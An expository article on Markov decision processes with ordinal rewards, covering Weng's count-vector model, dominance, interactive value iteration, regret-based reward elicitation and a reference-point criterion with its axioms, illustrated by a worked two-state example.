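# Sequential decisions with ordered rewards: ordinal Markov decision processes and qualitative decision criteria

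## Markov decision processes, and what numeric rewards assume

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step a decision maker observes the state of a system, picks an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to a new state, partly by chance. The model underlies much of automated planning and also reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from the rewards it receives. In the usual version every reward is a number, and the best way to act is the one with the largest expected total reward. Weng (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, proposed a variant, the ordinal reward MDP, whose rewards are elements of an ordered finite set, so the decision maker knows which of any two rewards is better but not by how much.

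### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), and a reward function R(s, a). P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The process is called Markov because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It is stationary if it stays the same at every step, and deterministic if it never picks an action at random. Following a policy produces a history, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂ and so on.

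Each history carries a stream of rewards, and the planner has to turn that stream into one number. The usual way is the discounted sum

R(s₀, a₁) + β R(s₁, a₂) + β² R(s₂, a₃) + …

where the discount factor β is at least 0 and less than 1. With β = 0.5, a reward one step later counts half as much. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the process never ends: a reward r at every step, forever, adds up to r/(1 − β). A planner can use the plain total or the average per step instead, though the plain total may fail to converge over an infinite history.

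Since transitions are random, a policy π can produce many histories, each with its own probability. Its value function v(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the process starts in state s. One policy is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high in every state. Two policies can be incomparable, each better from a different starting state, but with numeric rewards some stationary deterministic policy is always at least as good as every other policy in every state.

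Finding it does not require going through all histories. The value of a policy in a state equals the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the system goes next:

v(s) = R(s, π(s)) + β Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) v(s′)

with the sum running over the possible next states s′. If the decision maker takes the best action at every step, the same reasoning gives the Bellman equation for the optimal value V:

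V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

A planner can solve this equation by starting with V = 0 everywhere and repeatedly replacing V with the right-hand side until the values settle. Reinforcement learning often works with the quantity inside the braces, the Q-value Q(s, a), which is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the Q-learning algorithm estimates Q-values from experience. After each step, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action.

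All of this adds and averages rewards, which makes sense only if the rewards are numbers of the right kind.

### An example with two answers

Weng gives a small example with two states, three reward levels (top, middle and bottom) and β = 0.5. In state 1, the decision maker chooses between a safe and a risky action. The safe action earns the middle reward and keeps the system in state 1. The risky action earns the top reward, and the system then stays in state 1 or moves to state 2 with equal probability. State 2 has a single action, which earns the bottom reward and returns the system to state 1. There are therefore two stationary deterministic policies, one safe and one risky.

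Let t, m and b be the numbers for top, middle and bottom. Starting in state 1, the safe policy has a value v that satisfies v = m + 0.5v, so v = 2m. For the risky policy there are two equations, one for each state:

v(1) = t + 0.5 × (0.5 v(1) + 0.5 v(2))

v(2) = b + 0.5 v(1)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.625 v(1) = t + 0.25b, so v(1) = 1.6t + 0.4b. The coefficients are the expected discounted number of times the risky policy earns the top and the bottom reward. They add up to 2, which is also the discounted number of times the safe policy earns the middle reward.

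Suppose the designer knows only that top beats middle and middle beats bottom, and assigns them rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The risky policy is then worth 3.2 and the safe one 2. Another designer with the same ranking assigns 10, 9 and 0, which makes the risky policy worth 16 and the safe one 18. Both assignments respect the order, but they favor different policies.

Applying the Bellman equation repeatedly shows when the two cases begin to differ. With rewards 2, 1, 0, the risky action scores higher in every round, and the estimates for state 1 are 2, 2.5, 2.875, 3.03 and so on, approaching 3.2. With rewards 10, 9, 0, the risky action scores higher only in the first round, by 10 to 9. From the second round on, the scores include future rewards and the safe action scores higher, starting at 14 to 12.5, because the risky action's gain of one unit does not make up for its occasional loss of nine.

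### Which changes of the numbers matter

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant λ and adding a constant c does not change the ranking of policies. It multiplies the value of every policy by λ and then adds c/(1 − β), which is the same for all policies. Weng (2012) proves this as a lemma in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*. In the example, multiplying the rewards 2, 1, 0 by 3 and adding 4 gives 10, 7, 4, and the risky policy still ranks first.

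| Top, middle, bottom | Risky policy | Safe policy | Better policy | Middle reward if top = 1 and bottom = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 3.2 | 2 | risky | 0.5 |
| 10, 7, 4 | 17.6 | 14 | risky | 0.5 |
| 10, 9, 0 | 16 | 18 | safe | 0.9 |

The shift is harmless only because all the histories under comparison have the same length. Weng notes that the result fails in an MDP with an absorbing state in which no action is taken, that is, when the process can stop. For example, state 1 could have a third action, quitting, which earns the middle reward once and ends the process. With rewards 2, 1 and 0, quitting is worth 1 and is the worst of the three options. Subtracting 3 from every reward gives −1, −2 and −3. The risky policy is then worth −2.8, the safe policy −4 and quitting −2, so quitting becomes the best. Every further step now adds a negative reward, which favours short histories.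 The zero earned after stopping is in effect another reward level, which the shift did not change.

When all episodes have the same length, rescaling and shifting the rewards doesn't change the optimal policies, so the designer can always set the best reward to 1 and the worst to 0. With only two reward levels, this fixes both values, so any two numbers in the right order lead to the same optimal policies. Problems where reaching a goal counts as success and everything else counts as nothing are of this kind, so the designer doesn't need to decide how much the goal is worth. In the example, if the middle reward were as bad as the bottom one, the risky policy would win for any two numbers in the right order (1.6t + 0.4b against 2b), and if it were as good as the top one, the safe policy would always win.

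With three levels one number remains free, the position of the middle reward between 0 and 1, and with n levels there are n − 2 such numbers. In the example the whole comparison turns on whether the middle reward lies above or below 0.8. The ranking allows any position strictly between 0 and 1, so it is silent on the only thing that matters. (Weng's 2012 paper puts the difficulty at "more than three" different rewards, but the example from the year before already has it at three.)

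### Ordinal and cardinal scales

The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by the transformations that preserve their information, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. An ordinal scale carries only order, so any increasing transformation preserves it. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which runs from 1 to 10, is ordinal, so the gap between 3 and 4 can't be meaningfully compared with the gap between 8 and 9. An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, also carries the relative size of differences, so only multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant preserves it. A valuation of outcomes on an interval scale is called a cardinal utility. The transformations that preserve the optimal policies of an MDP are those of an interval scale, so anyone who maximizes the expected sum of numeric rewards is treating them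 as cardinal, knowingly or not.

Averages of ordinal numbers have no stable meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a simpler example than Weng's. One gamble gives an outcome ranked 2 or 4 with equal chances, and another gives 0 or 5 with equal chances, so their averages are 3 and 2.5. Replacing the 5 with 10 leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

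Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed to get the information that numeric rewards need beyond an ordering from choices between lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until they are indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The number expresses an attitude to risk, because it depends on how large a chance of the worst outcome the person would accept for a chance at the best one.

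Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that such a scale exists, with expected utility representing the person's preferences, if and only if those preferences over lotteries meet four conditions. They must be complete (any two lotteries can be compared) and transitive. They must be continuous, meaning that for any outcome ranked between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good. They must also satisfy independence, meaning that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

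Independence and continuity both have critics. The French economist Maurice Allais found that many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing, yet prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. No assignment of utilities reproduces both choices, and many people who make them do not think they have made a mistake. Critics of continuity object that they would not risk their life for $10 at any odds. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

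The lottery idea explains the threshold of 0.8 in the two-state example. Four-fifths of the risky policy's discounted rewards are top rewards and one-fifth are bottom rewards, so the policy is like a lottery with an 80 percent chance of the top reward. A person who values the middle reward at 0.9 would give it up only for a better than 90 percent chance of the top one, and so would reject the risky policy. Someone who values it at 0.5 would accept.

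The four-fifths, however, mixes chance with time. Some of the bottom rewards come in histories that went badly, and others simply come later in the same history as top ones. The discounted sum therefore uses one set of numbers both to weigh outcomes against their chances and to trade a reward at one moment against a reward at another. In Weng's decision-theoretic terms, the standard criterion is expected utility over histories, with the further assumption that the utility of a history is a sum over its steps. Lotteries over single rewards do not establish that assumption. Economists have argued over whether numbers obtained from lotteries mean anything where there is no risk. The survey *Expected utility* (2002) cites Leonard Savage, who in 1954 warned against confusing such numbers with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and Kenneth Arrow, who called cardinal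 utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Anyone who shares that view needs a separate reason for adding rewards along a history, and some theorems state what preferences over whole histories must be like to justify the sum.

### Where the numbers come from in practice

Research on self-driving cars provides a real case similar to the example. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) collected 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. For nine of them, they could calculate the total reward of three trips: one where the car crashes halfway, one where it never leaves its parking place, and one where it arrives. Almost everyone would rank these trips in that order, from worst to best, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total than staying parked.

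The remaining two had the order right, which still left open where between crashing and arriving the parked car should stand. That position fixes the accepted risk, through the equation

G(parked) = p G(arrives) + (1 − p) G(crashes)

where G is the total reward of a trip and p is the chance of arriving at which driving and staying put are equally good. Knox and colleagues converted p into kilometres per collision and compared the result with rough figures for American drivers. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than their estimate for a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often. One of the nine belonged to a racing video game, where real-world safety is beside the point, but the others have no such excuse.

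One defence of the low penalties is that a learning program penalised too heavily for crashing may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true weight as the driving improves. The defence does explain how such numbers arise. In all eight cases where the researchers described their procedure, they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the program drove acceptably, without measuring anyone's preferences.

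In other problems the information is ordinal from the start. Weng describes a robot crossing terrain whose zones can be labelled safe, mildly dangerous, dangerous or very dangerous from past observations. Experiments and statistics can supply the probability that the robot slips on a patch of ground, but no comparable experiment shows how many mildly dangerous steps equal one very dangerous step. Weng's other example is a strategy video game in which a computer player decides what to build next, and it is hard to justify a numeric score for each decision.

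Verbal ratings raise the same problem. When people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, the step from 5 to 6 may not be as large as the step from 6 to 7. Developers of language models collect many such ratings by asking people whether one answer is "slightly better" or "significantly better" than another, then use them to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, list several ways developers have turned these grades into numbers. For Llama 2, Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades of preference; another group multiplied the training loss by 3, 2 or 1; a third converted the grades to probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. Afsharrad and colleagues object that no account of how people assign grades supports any of these choices. Their method learns the boundaries between grades from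 the data, but it still produces a numeric reward, and the spacing of that reward depends on an assumed curve, usually the logistic one, for how a difference in quality turns into a grade.

A win, a draw and a loss have a clear order, but their numeric values depend on the scoring rule. A draw is worth half a win in chess tournaments and a third of a win in most football leagues, and a team that needs points will take different risks under the two rules. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) and *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019), which both deal with planning by simulated play, start from Weng's model because there is no obvious way to add up outcomes when the distances between them have no meaning.

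Medicine is a harder case because any finite rewards may be wrong. Zap and colleagues point out that, with numeric rewards, curing enough patients makes up for one death. A designer who rejects that trade would need to give death an infinitely bad reward, but ordinary averaging doesn't work with infinite rewards. An ordered scale can put death at the bottom, though whether a policy then avoids it depends on how the planner compares policies.

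Suppose a planner knows the exact transition probabilities but only the ranking of the rewards. In the two-state example, one policy earns the middle reward at every step, and the other earns mostly top rewards and some bottom ones. What would it mean to call one of them the best policy?

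## Counting ordered rewards, and asking about what the counts leave open

Ordinal rewards can be ranked and counted but not added. An ordinal reward MDP assigns each state-action pair one of finitely many levels r₁ < r₂ < … < rₖ, so a history produces a sequence of levels, such as top, bottom, top. Comparing whole sequences is unworkable when histories are long or never end, so Weng summarises each history in a count vector, which lists how often each level occurred.

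### From histories to count vectors

A history's rewards can be summarized by total, average or discounted counts. In the two-state example, the history top, bottom, top has one bottom reward, no middle one and two top ones, so its total counts, listed from bottom to top, are (1, 0, 2). Dividing these by the length of the history gives the average counts, (1/3, 0, 2/3). The discounted counts weight the three steps by 1, 0.5 and 0.25, since β = 0.5, which gives (0.5, 0, 1.25).

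From then on the planner assumes that only the counts matter. The history top, top, bottom has the same total and average counts as top, bottom, top, so a planner who uses those counts must be indifferent between them. A doctor who thinks three bad days in a row are worse than three scattered ones can't express this unless she includes the number of consecutive bad days so far in the state and gives the third its own, lower reward level.

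Discounted counts do separate the two histories, because top, top, bottom gives (0.25, 0, 1.5), but they need a numerical discount factor even though the rewards are only ordered. With β = 0.5, two top rewards at the next step weigh exactly as much as one top reward now, and the same rate applies to every level. Weng points out that the standard model makes the same assumptions. If the levels are numbers, a history's discounted sum is the sum of each level times its discounted count.

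The planner computes a policy's expected count vector over all the histories the policy can produce, which averages over chance as well as time. A policy that tosses a coin once and then earns only top or only bottom rewards forever therefore has the same expected counts as one that tosses a coin at every step to decide that step's reward.

The expected counts can be computed by applying the earlier recursion for the value of a policy to an MDP with vector rewards. Each level becomes a vector with a 1 in that level's position and 0 elsewhere, so bottom is (1, 0, 0), middle is (0, 1, 0) and top is (0, 0, 1). The recursion then applies to each entry separately. For the safe policy, it is v = (0, 1, 0) + 0.5v, so v = (0, 2, 0). For the risky policy, it gives (0.4, 0, 1.6), the same coefficients as before. With the bottom reward at 0, the top reward at 1 and the middle reward at u, the safe policy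 is worth 2u and the risky one 1.6, so the risky policy is better when u is below the threshold of 0.8.

A planner can also describe all the count vectors that any policy could produce, including policies that choose at random. Let f(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use these visitation frequencies in place of policies. A set of nonnegative numbers f(s, a) belongs to some policy if and only if every state s′ balances:

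Σ f(s′, a) = α(s′) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) f(s, a)

The left sum is over the actions in s′, the right sum is over all states and actions, and α(s′) is the probability that the process starts in s′. The count of a level is the sum of f(s, a) over the state-action pairs that earn it, so linear equations and inequalities also describe the reachable count vectors.

In the example, let x and y be the frequencies of the safe and the risky action in state 1, and z the frequency of the only action in state 2. If the process starts in state 1, the balance conditions reduce to 0.5x + 0.625y = 1 and z = 0.25y. The reachable count vectors are therefore (0.25y, 2 − 1.25y, y), with y from 0 to 1.6, which form a straight line from the safe policy to the risky one. A policy that picks the risky action half the time lies on this line at about (0.22, 0.89, 0.89). For any u, the value is linear along the line, so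 one of the two ends is always best. At u = 0.8, the value is 1.6 everywhere on the line.

### What the order alone can decide

Without knowing u, the planner can compare policies by counting, for each level, the rewards at that level or better. The safe policy earns no top rewards and 2 rewards that are middle or better. The risky policy earns 1.6 top rewards and no middle ones, so its count is 1.6 at both levels. A policy dominates another if its count is at least as high at every level, which is first-order stochastic dominance with counts in place of probabilities. Neither policy dominates here, because the risky one earns more top rewards and the safe one earns more that are middle or better. If state 2 gave the middle reward instead of the bottom one, the risky policy would earn 0.4 middle rewards and 1.6 top ones, and it would dominate the safe policy.

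*From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) shows that a policy's value equals the lowest reward times the total count, plus, for each gap between neighbouring levels, the size of the gap times the number of rewards above it. The gaps are positive for any numbers in the right order, so a dominating policy is at least as good whichever such numbers are used.

The converse also holds for policies with equal total counts. If a policy trails at some level, a designer can choose reward values that put nearly all the distance between best and worst into the gap just below that level, and the policy loses. In the example, the risky policy's lead of 1.6 top rewards contributes 1.6 × (1 − u), and the safe policy's lead of 0.4 rewards at the middle level or better contributes 0.4u. The two are equal at u = 0.8.

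The same paper covers the case where a designer can't rank single rewards but can rank whole histories, such as a car trip that ends in a crash below one that reaches its destination. The designer needs as many ranked histories as there are reward levels, and no history's count vector may be a weighted sum of the others'. The planner can then write every policy's counts as a weighted sum of those histories' counts and apply the dominance test to the weights.

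Dominance is a partial order, so it may leave many policies undominated. The number of undominated vectors can grow exponentially with the numbers of states and actions. A planner who can't list them all can use a smaller set, chosen so that for every undominated vector, some vector in the set is at least as large in every entry after being multiplied by 1 + ε.

The simplest way to complete the ranking is the lexicographic order, which ranks the policy with more top rewards first, breaks ties by comparing the second level, and so on. In the example, the risky policy wins by 1.6 top rewards to 0. Weng objects that this order allows no compensation, since it ranks a single top reward above a hundred second-best ones. A planner who starts at the bottom instead, and first minimizes the number of worst rewards, picks the safe policy. That version suits someone who will not trade deaths for cures,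 but it also rejects a treatment that cures everyone else if it raises the chance of one death at all. Weng builds two less drastic complete criteria on the same counts, one with a reference point and the other with quantiles.

### Interactive value iteration

A planner can also leave the ranking incomplete and ask someone about the comparisons that matter, as Weng and Zanuttini (2013) propose in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*. They assume a tutor who can say which of two collections of rewards she prefers, and whose preferences fit a fixed but unstated number for each reward level. The planner keeps track of every assignment of numbers to levels that is compatible with her answers so far. At the start, these are all the assignments that respect the order of the levels, with 0 for the lowest and 1 for the highest.

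The planner then runs ordinary value iteration, except that each round produces a count vector for every action instead of a number. To choose between two such vectors v and v′, it first applies the dominance test, which is cheap. If that fails, it solves a linear program that looks, among all reward numbers r still possible, for those that make v look worst against v′:

minimize (v − v′) · r

where the dot means multiplying the entries in pairs and adding the products. If the minimum is zero or more, v is at least as good whatever the true numbers are. If not, the planner repeats the check with v and v′ exchanged. Only if this fails too does the tutor get a question. When she prefers v, the planner adds the condition (v − v′) · r ≥ 0, which rules out part of the remaining reward numbers and may settle later comparisons without her. The rounds continue until the vectors hardly change.

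In the example, the first round compares (0, 1, 0) for the safe action with (0, 0, 1) for the risky one, and the risky action dominates. In the second round the vectors are (0, 1, 0.5) and (0.25, 0, 1.25). The risky action's value minus the safe action's is 0.75 − u, which can be positive or negative, so the tutor has to decide. Multiplying both vectors by four and cancelling the rewards they share reduces the question to whether three top rewards and one bottom reward are better than four middle rewards.

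A tutor who values the middle reward at 0.5 says yes, so u is at most 0.75. In later rounds the risky action is better if u is below 0.8125, then 0.797, and so on towards 0.8. These thresholds are all above 0.75, so she gets no further questions. A tutor who values the middle reward at 0.9 says no. In the third round the threshold is 0.8, and she has to compare four top rewards and one bottom reward with five middle ones. She says no again. The threshold then stays at 0.8, so she needs to answer only two questions and never has to give a number for the middle reward.

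The raw questions are more complicated. In the second round, the tutor would have to compare one middle reward plus half a top reward with a quarter of a bottom reward plus one and a quarter top rewards. Multiplying and cancelling to simplify this is valid only if her preferences are based on fixed numerical values for the rewards. With ten reward levels, a question may contain ten fractions.

The assumption of fixed numbers is hard to check from the tutor's answers. Lexicographic preferences would violate it, but any finite list of answers based on them fits some set of numbers in which the middle reward is very close to the bottom one.

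### How many questions

Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. In *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015) found that the original procedure still uses many more questions than necessary, and they changed it in three ways.

In the original procedure, the planner asks a question as soon as it meets a comparison it can't settle. Gilbert and colleagues have it compute the vectors for all actions first, because if one action beats two others, it doesn't need to compare those two. They also put the most informative questions first. Their most effective rule randomly draws 5,000 sets of reward numbers from those still possible and picks the question that splits them most evenly.

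The last change lets the planner accept a vector that might be slightly worse, within a margin of e⁻ᵗ in round t. Early comparisons cover only a few steps and often don't matter later. With the reward numbers 10, 9 and 0, for example, the risky action looked better only in the first round. The margin shrinks towards zero, so early mistakes do not last.

Gilbert and colleagues tried the changes on randomly generated problems and on two simulated applications. In one application, a program moves computing resources between two servers as demand changes (90 states and 10 actions). In the other, a program prompts a person with dementia through a task such as handwashing, giving enough help without being intrusive. The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs as they added the changes one after another.

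| Application | Original procedure | Questions delayed | Also ordered by information | Also tolerating early mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 188.65 | 108.9 | 86.9 | 66.3 |
| Handwashing | 169.85 | 114.7 | 77.85 | 71.2 |

On random problems with 5 actions and 10 reward levels, the original procedure needed around 80 questions for 100 states and 120 for 300 states. With all three changes, it needed about 40 for 300 states. Adding reward levels raised the number of questions much faster than adding states did, which makes sense because n levels leave n − 2 reward values undetermined regardless of the number of states. The reward values in these tests were random and no person answered the questions, so we can't tell from the results how many a real tutor could answer.

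Delaying the questions further reduces how many are needed. In a preliminary test, postponing them for three rounds at a time reduced the number of questions to about 25 on a random problem with 50 states and 10 levels. But the planner then has to keep several candidate vectors for each state, and their number can grow very large. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy take the questions out of planning entirely. They approximate the set of undominated vectors without the user's help, and use preferences separately to narrow down the reward numbers.

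### A tutor who makes mistakes

Interactive value iteration treats every answer as final. A single wrong answer can rule out the true reward numbers, and a few contradictory answers can leave no numbers that fit them all. The people in Allais's experiment would cause the same problem even without making a mistake, because no set of utilities can reproduce their choices.

Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier, in *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor*, assume instead that the tutor prefers v to v′ with probability

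1 / (1 + exp(−c (v − v′) · r))

where c measures how precise she is. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of noisy comparisons. At c = 0 she answers at random, and as c grows her errors disappear. Suppose she values the middle reward at 0.5, so the risky policy is worth 1.6 and the safe one 1. With c = 1 she picks the risky policy about 65 percent of the time, and with c = 10 more than 99 percent of the time. Her answers are least reliable where the two options are nearly equal.

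The planner estimates the reward numbers that best fit her answers so far. To measure the uncertainty in these estimates, it draws many random samples from her answers, with replacement, and fits the numbers again to each sample. The spread of the fitted values gives an interval for each reward number, and from these an interval for the probability that she prefers v. If that whole interval lies on one side of one half, the planner uses the prediction. Otherwise it asks her and fits the model again.

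Weng and colleagues also consider a planner that doesn't know the transition probabilities. Their program uses Q-learning, but keeps a vector of counts for each state and action instead of a single Q-value. They tested it on random problems with 5 actions, for 100,000 steps each. With 20 reward levels, the program asked the tutor to decide roughly 10 to 16 percent of the comparisons, and this share rose with the number of states and reward levels. On average, its estimated values differed from those of a program that always consulted the tutor by less than 1 percent of the largest single reward.

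The tutor does more work than these percentages suggest. Every step of the algorithm involves at least one comparison, so asking the tutor about a tenth of them takes some 10,000 questions, compared with about a hundred for interactive value iteration. A simulated tutor can answer that many, but a person can't. Weng and colleagues call the results preliminary and name better questioning strategies as future work.

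### Elicitation by regret

Regan and Boutilier have the user give a lower and an upper bound on the reward for every state and action, instead of a ranking. For any rewards within these bounds, a policy's regret is the value it loses against the best policy for those rewards. The planner looks for the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. It therefore always has a policy to recommend, with a limit on how much value that policy could lose against the best one.

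In the two-state example, suppose u can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The safe policy's regret is largest at u = 0, where it is worth 0 and the risky policy is worth 1.6, a regret of 1.6. The risky policy's regret is largest at u = 1, where it is worth 1.6 and the safe policy is worth 2, a regret of 0.4. A policy that takes the risky action about 76 percent of the time has counts (0.32, 0.4, 1.28) and a regret of at most 0.32, whatever u is. Mixing helps here because the planner is guarding against all values of u at once. For any single known value, one of the two pure policies is at least as good.

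Other researchers had mostly chosen the policy with the best worst-case value. In the example, that is the pure risky policy, since its value is 1.6 whatever u is. "Worst case" here means the least favorable values of the unknown numbers, not bad luck while following the policy.

Finding the policy with the smallest regret takes a lot of computation. Regan and Boutilier treat the problem as a game against an adversary who picks the reward numbers and a rival policy. The planner finds the best policy against a short list of adversaries, then searches for the worst adversary for that policy, adds it to the list and repeats. The search for the adversary needs one yes-or-no variable for every state and action, which is feasible only for small problems. Letting these variables take fractional values makes the search much faster, and the error in the smallest regret averaged well under 10 percent.

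To reduce the regret, the planner asks the user whether a particular reward is at least b, the midpoint of its current bounds. The user can answer without naming a number, by choosing between that reward for certain and a lottery between the best and worst rewards. To decide which reward to ask about, Regan and Boutilier multiply the width of each reward's bounds by how often the current policy, or the adversary's, earns that reward. They found that this works better than using the width alone, because the planner doesn't ask about rewards that hardly affect the outcome.

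They tested this on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, hence 50 unknown rewards, and used a hidden reward function to generate the answers. On average the planner found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions. It could prove a policy optimal after fewer than 100, even though the bounds on the rewards still had 67.8 percent of their original total width. Asking about the widest bounds instead reduced the width to 15.6 percent but lowered the regret more slowly.

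On a server problem with 90 states and 10 actions, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which concerned only about 12 percent of the 900 rewards. Gilbert and colleagues used 66 to 189 questions on a server problem of the same size, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because Regan and Boutilier started from bounds instead of a ranking and asked about one reward at a time. Their *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2011) extends the method to rewards that are sums of several parts.

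The two groups disagree about which questions people find easy. Gilbert and colleagues think questions about bounds can be hard to answer and prefer to ask users to compare collections of rewards. Regan and Boutilier consider a yes-or-no question about a single reward easier than naming its value, but they warn that a user may call a state good because it leads to other good states, and so answer about its long-term value when the planner wants its immediate reward. Comparing whole histories avoids this confusion but may overwhelm the user with irrelevant detail. For future work, they suggest summarising each history by how often the events that earn rewards occur in it, which would make their questions similar to those of interactive value iteration.

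## Scoring a policy by how often it beats a reference point

Dominance leaves many policies unranked, and interactive value iteration needs someone to answer questions. A planner can avoid both problems by fixing a benchmark at the start and preferring the policy that does best against it. In Weng's criterion, the benchmark is a distribution of rewards, which he calls a reference point. A policy's score is the chance that a random draw from its rewards is at least as good as an independent draw from the benchmark.

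### The criterion

Number the reward levels from the worst, r₁, to the best, rₙ. Dividing a policy's expected counts by their total gives the share fᵢ of its rewards at each level. In the two-state example the discounted counts add up to 2, so the shares, from bottom to top, are (0, 1, 0) for the safe policy and (0.2, 0, 0.8) for the risky one. Let b₁, …, bₙ be the benchmark's shares, and let Bᵢ = b₁ + … + bᵢ be its cumulative distribution, the share of the benchmark at level i or below. The score of a policy is

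φ(f) = f₁B₁ + f₂B₂ + … + fₙBₙ

A draw from the policy lands on level i with probability fᵢ, and it then matches or beats the benchmark's draw with probability Bᵢ.

Suppose the benchmark puts a third of its weight on each reward level. Then B is 1/3 for the bottom reward, 2/3 for the middle one and 1 for the top one. The safe policy scores 0.667 and the risky policy scores 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.867, so the risky policy ranks higher.

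The formula is an expected reward in which level i has reward Bᵢ, so the planner can replace each ordinal reward with its Bᵢ and run any ordinary MDP solver. With rewards of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the Bellman equation gives the safe policy a value of 1.333 in state 1 and the risky policy 1.733, which are twice their scores. Results for numeric MDPs also apply, and since Bᵢ never falls as i rises, the criterion never contradicts dominance.

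Each draw is a single reward, not a whole history, so a score of 0.867 is not the probability that one run of the policy beats one run of another policy.

### Ties

On a scale with few levels, two draws are often equal, and the formula above counts every tie as a win. A planner could instead count a tie as half a win, or not count it at all. The table shows the scores in the two-state example under all three rules, for three benchmarks.

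| Benchmark | Ties count as wins | Ties count half | Ties count nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | risky 0.867, safe 0.667 | risky 0.7, safe 0.5 | risky 0.533, safe 0.333 |
| The safe policy | risky 0.8, safe 1 | risky 0.8, safe 0.5 | risky 0.8, safe 0 |
| The risky policy | risky 0.84, safe 0.2 | risky 0.5, safe 0.2 | risky 0.16, safe 0.2 |

With the uniform benchmark, the tie rule doesn't affect the choice, because all three rules give evenly spaced rewards. With the safe policy as the benchmark, the tie rule decides the result. The safe policy always ties with itself, so it scores 1 if ties count as wins, and the planner keeps it. If ties count half, it scores 0.5 and the risky policy replaces it. With the risky policy as the benchmark, ignoring ties makes the safe policy score higher than the risky one. The safe policy's middle reward wins whenever the benchmark draws a bottom reward,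 but the risky policy must also draw a top reward to win.

If ties count as half a win, any policy scores exactly 0.5 against itself, so a score above 0.5 means an improvement on the benchmark. But this also limits which rewards a benchmark can produce, because the gap between the rewards of two neighbouring levels is the average of the benchmark's shares at those levels. With four levels, the middle gap can never exceed the sum of the other two, so no benchmark corresponds to the rewards 0, 1, 9 and 10. If ties count as full wins, each gap is the benchmark's share at the upper of the two levels, and any increasing rewards are possible.

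### The axioms

Weng derives the criterion from five conditions on how a person ranks collections of rewards, described by their count vectors.

A1 requires a complete and transitive ranking. This excludes dominance used alone and any rule that can go round in a circle.

A2 requires that adding the same reward to two collections never changes which is better. A person who will put up with one bottom reward but not two might prefer a top and a bottom reward to two middle ones, then reverse her choice once a bottom reward is added to both collections. A2 excludes her preferences, and also those of anyone who values the tenth top reward less than the first.

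A3, the Archimedean property, requires that any advantage, repeated often enough, outweighs any disadvantage. It rules out lexicographic orders, such as the preferences of a doctor for whom no number of cures makes up for one death.

Under A4, a single higher reward is at least as good as a single lower one. Two neighbouring levels can be equally good, but a lower level cannot rank above a higher one.

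Under A5, one level is neutral, meaning that adding a reward of that level makes a collection neither better nor worse. This excludes a person who welcomes every reward on the scale, even the lowest.

Weng proves that the first three axioms hold exactly when each level can be given a number u such that the person ranks collections by the sum of their rewards' numbers. The proof relies on the theory of measurement, in particular on how lengths get their numbers. Rods can be compared and laid end to end. Adding the same rod to two others doesn't change which is longer, and enough copies of a short rod exceed any long one. These facts are enough to give every rod a number such that the number of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their numbers. Count vectors with addition satisfy the same conditions, so each vector also gets a number. Since every vector is a combination of single rewards,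 its number is the sum of theirs.

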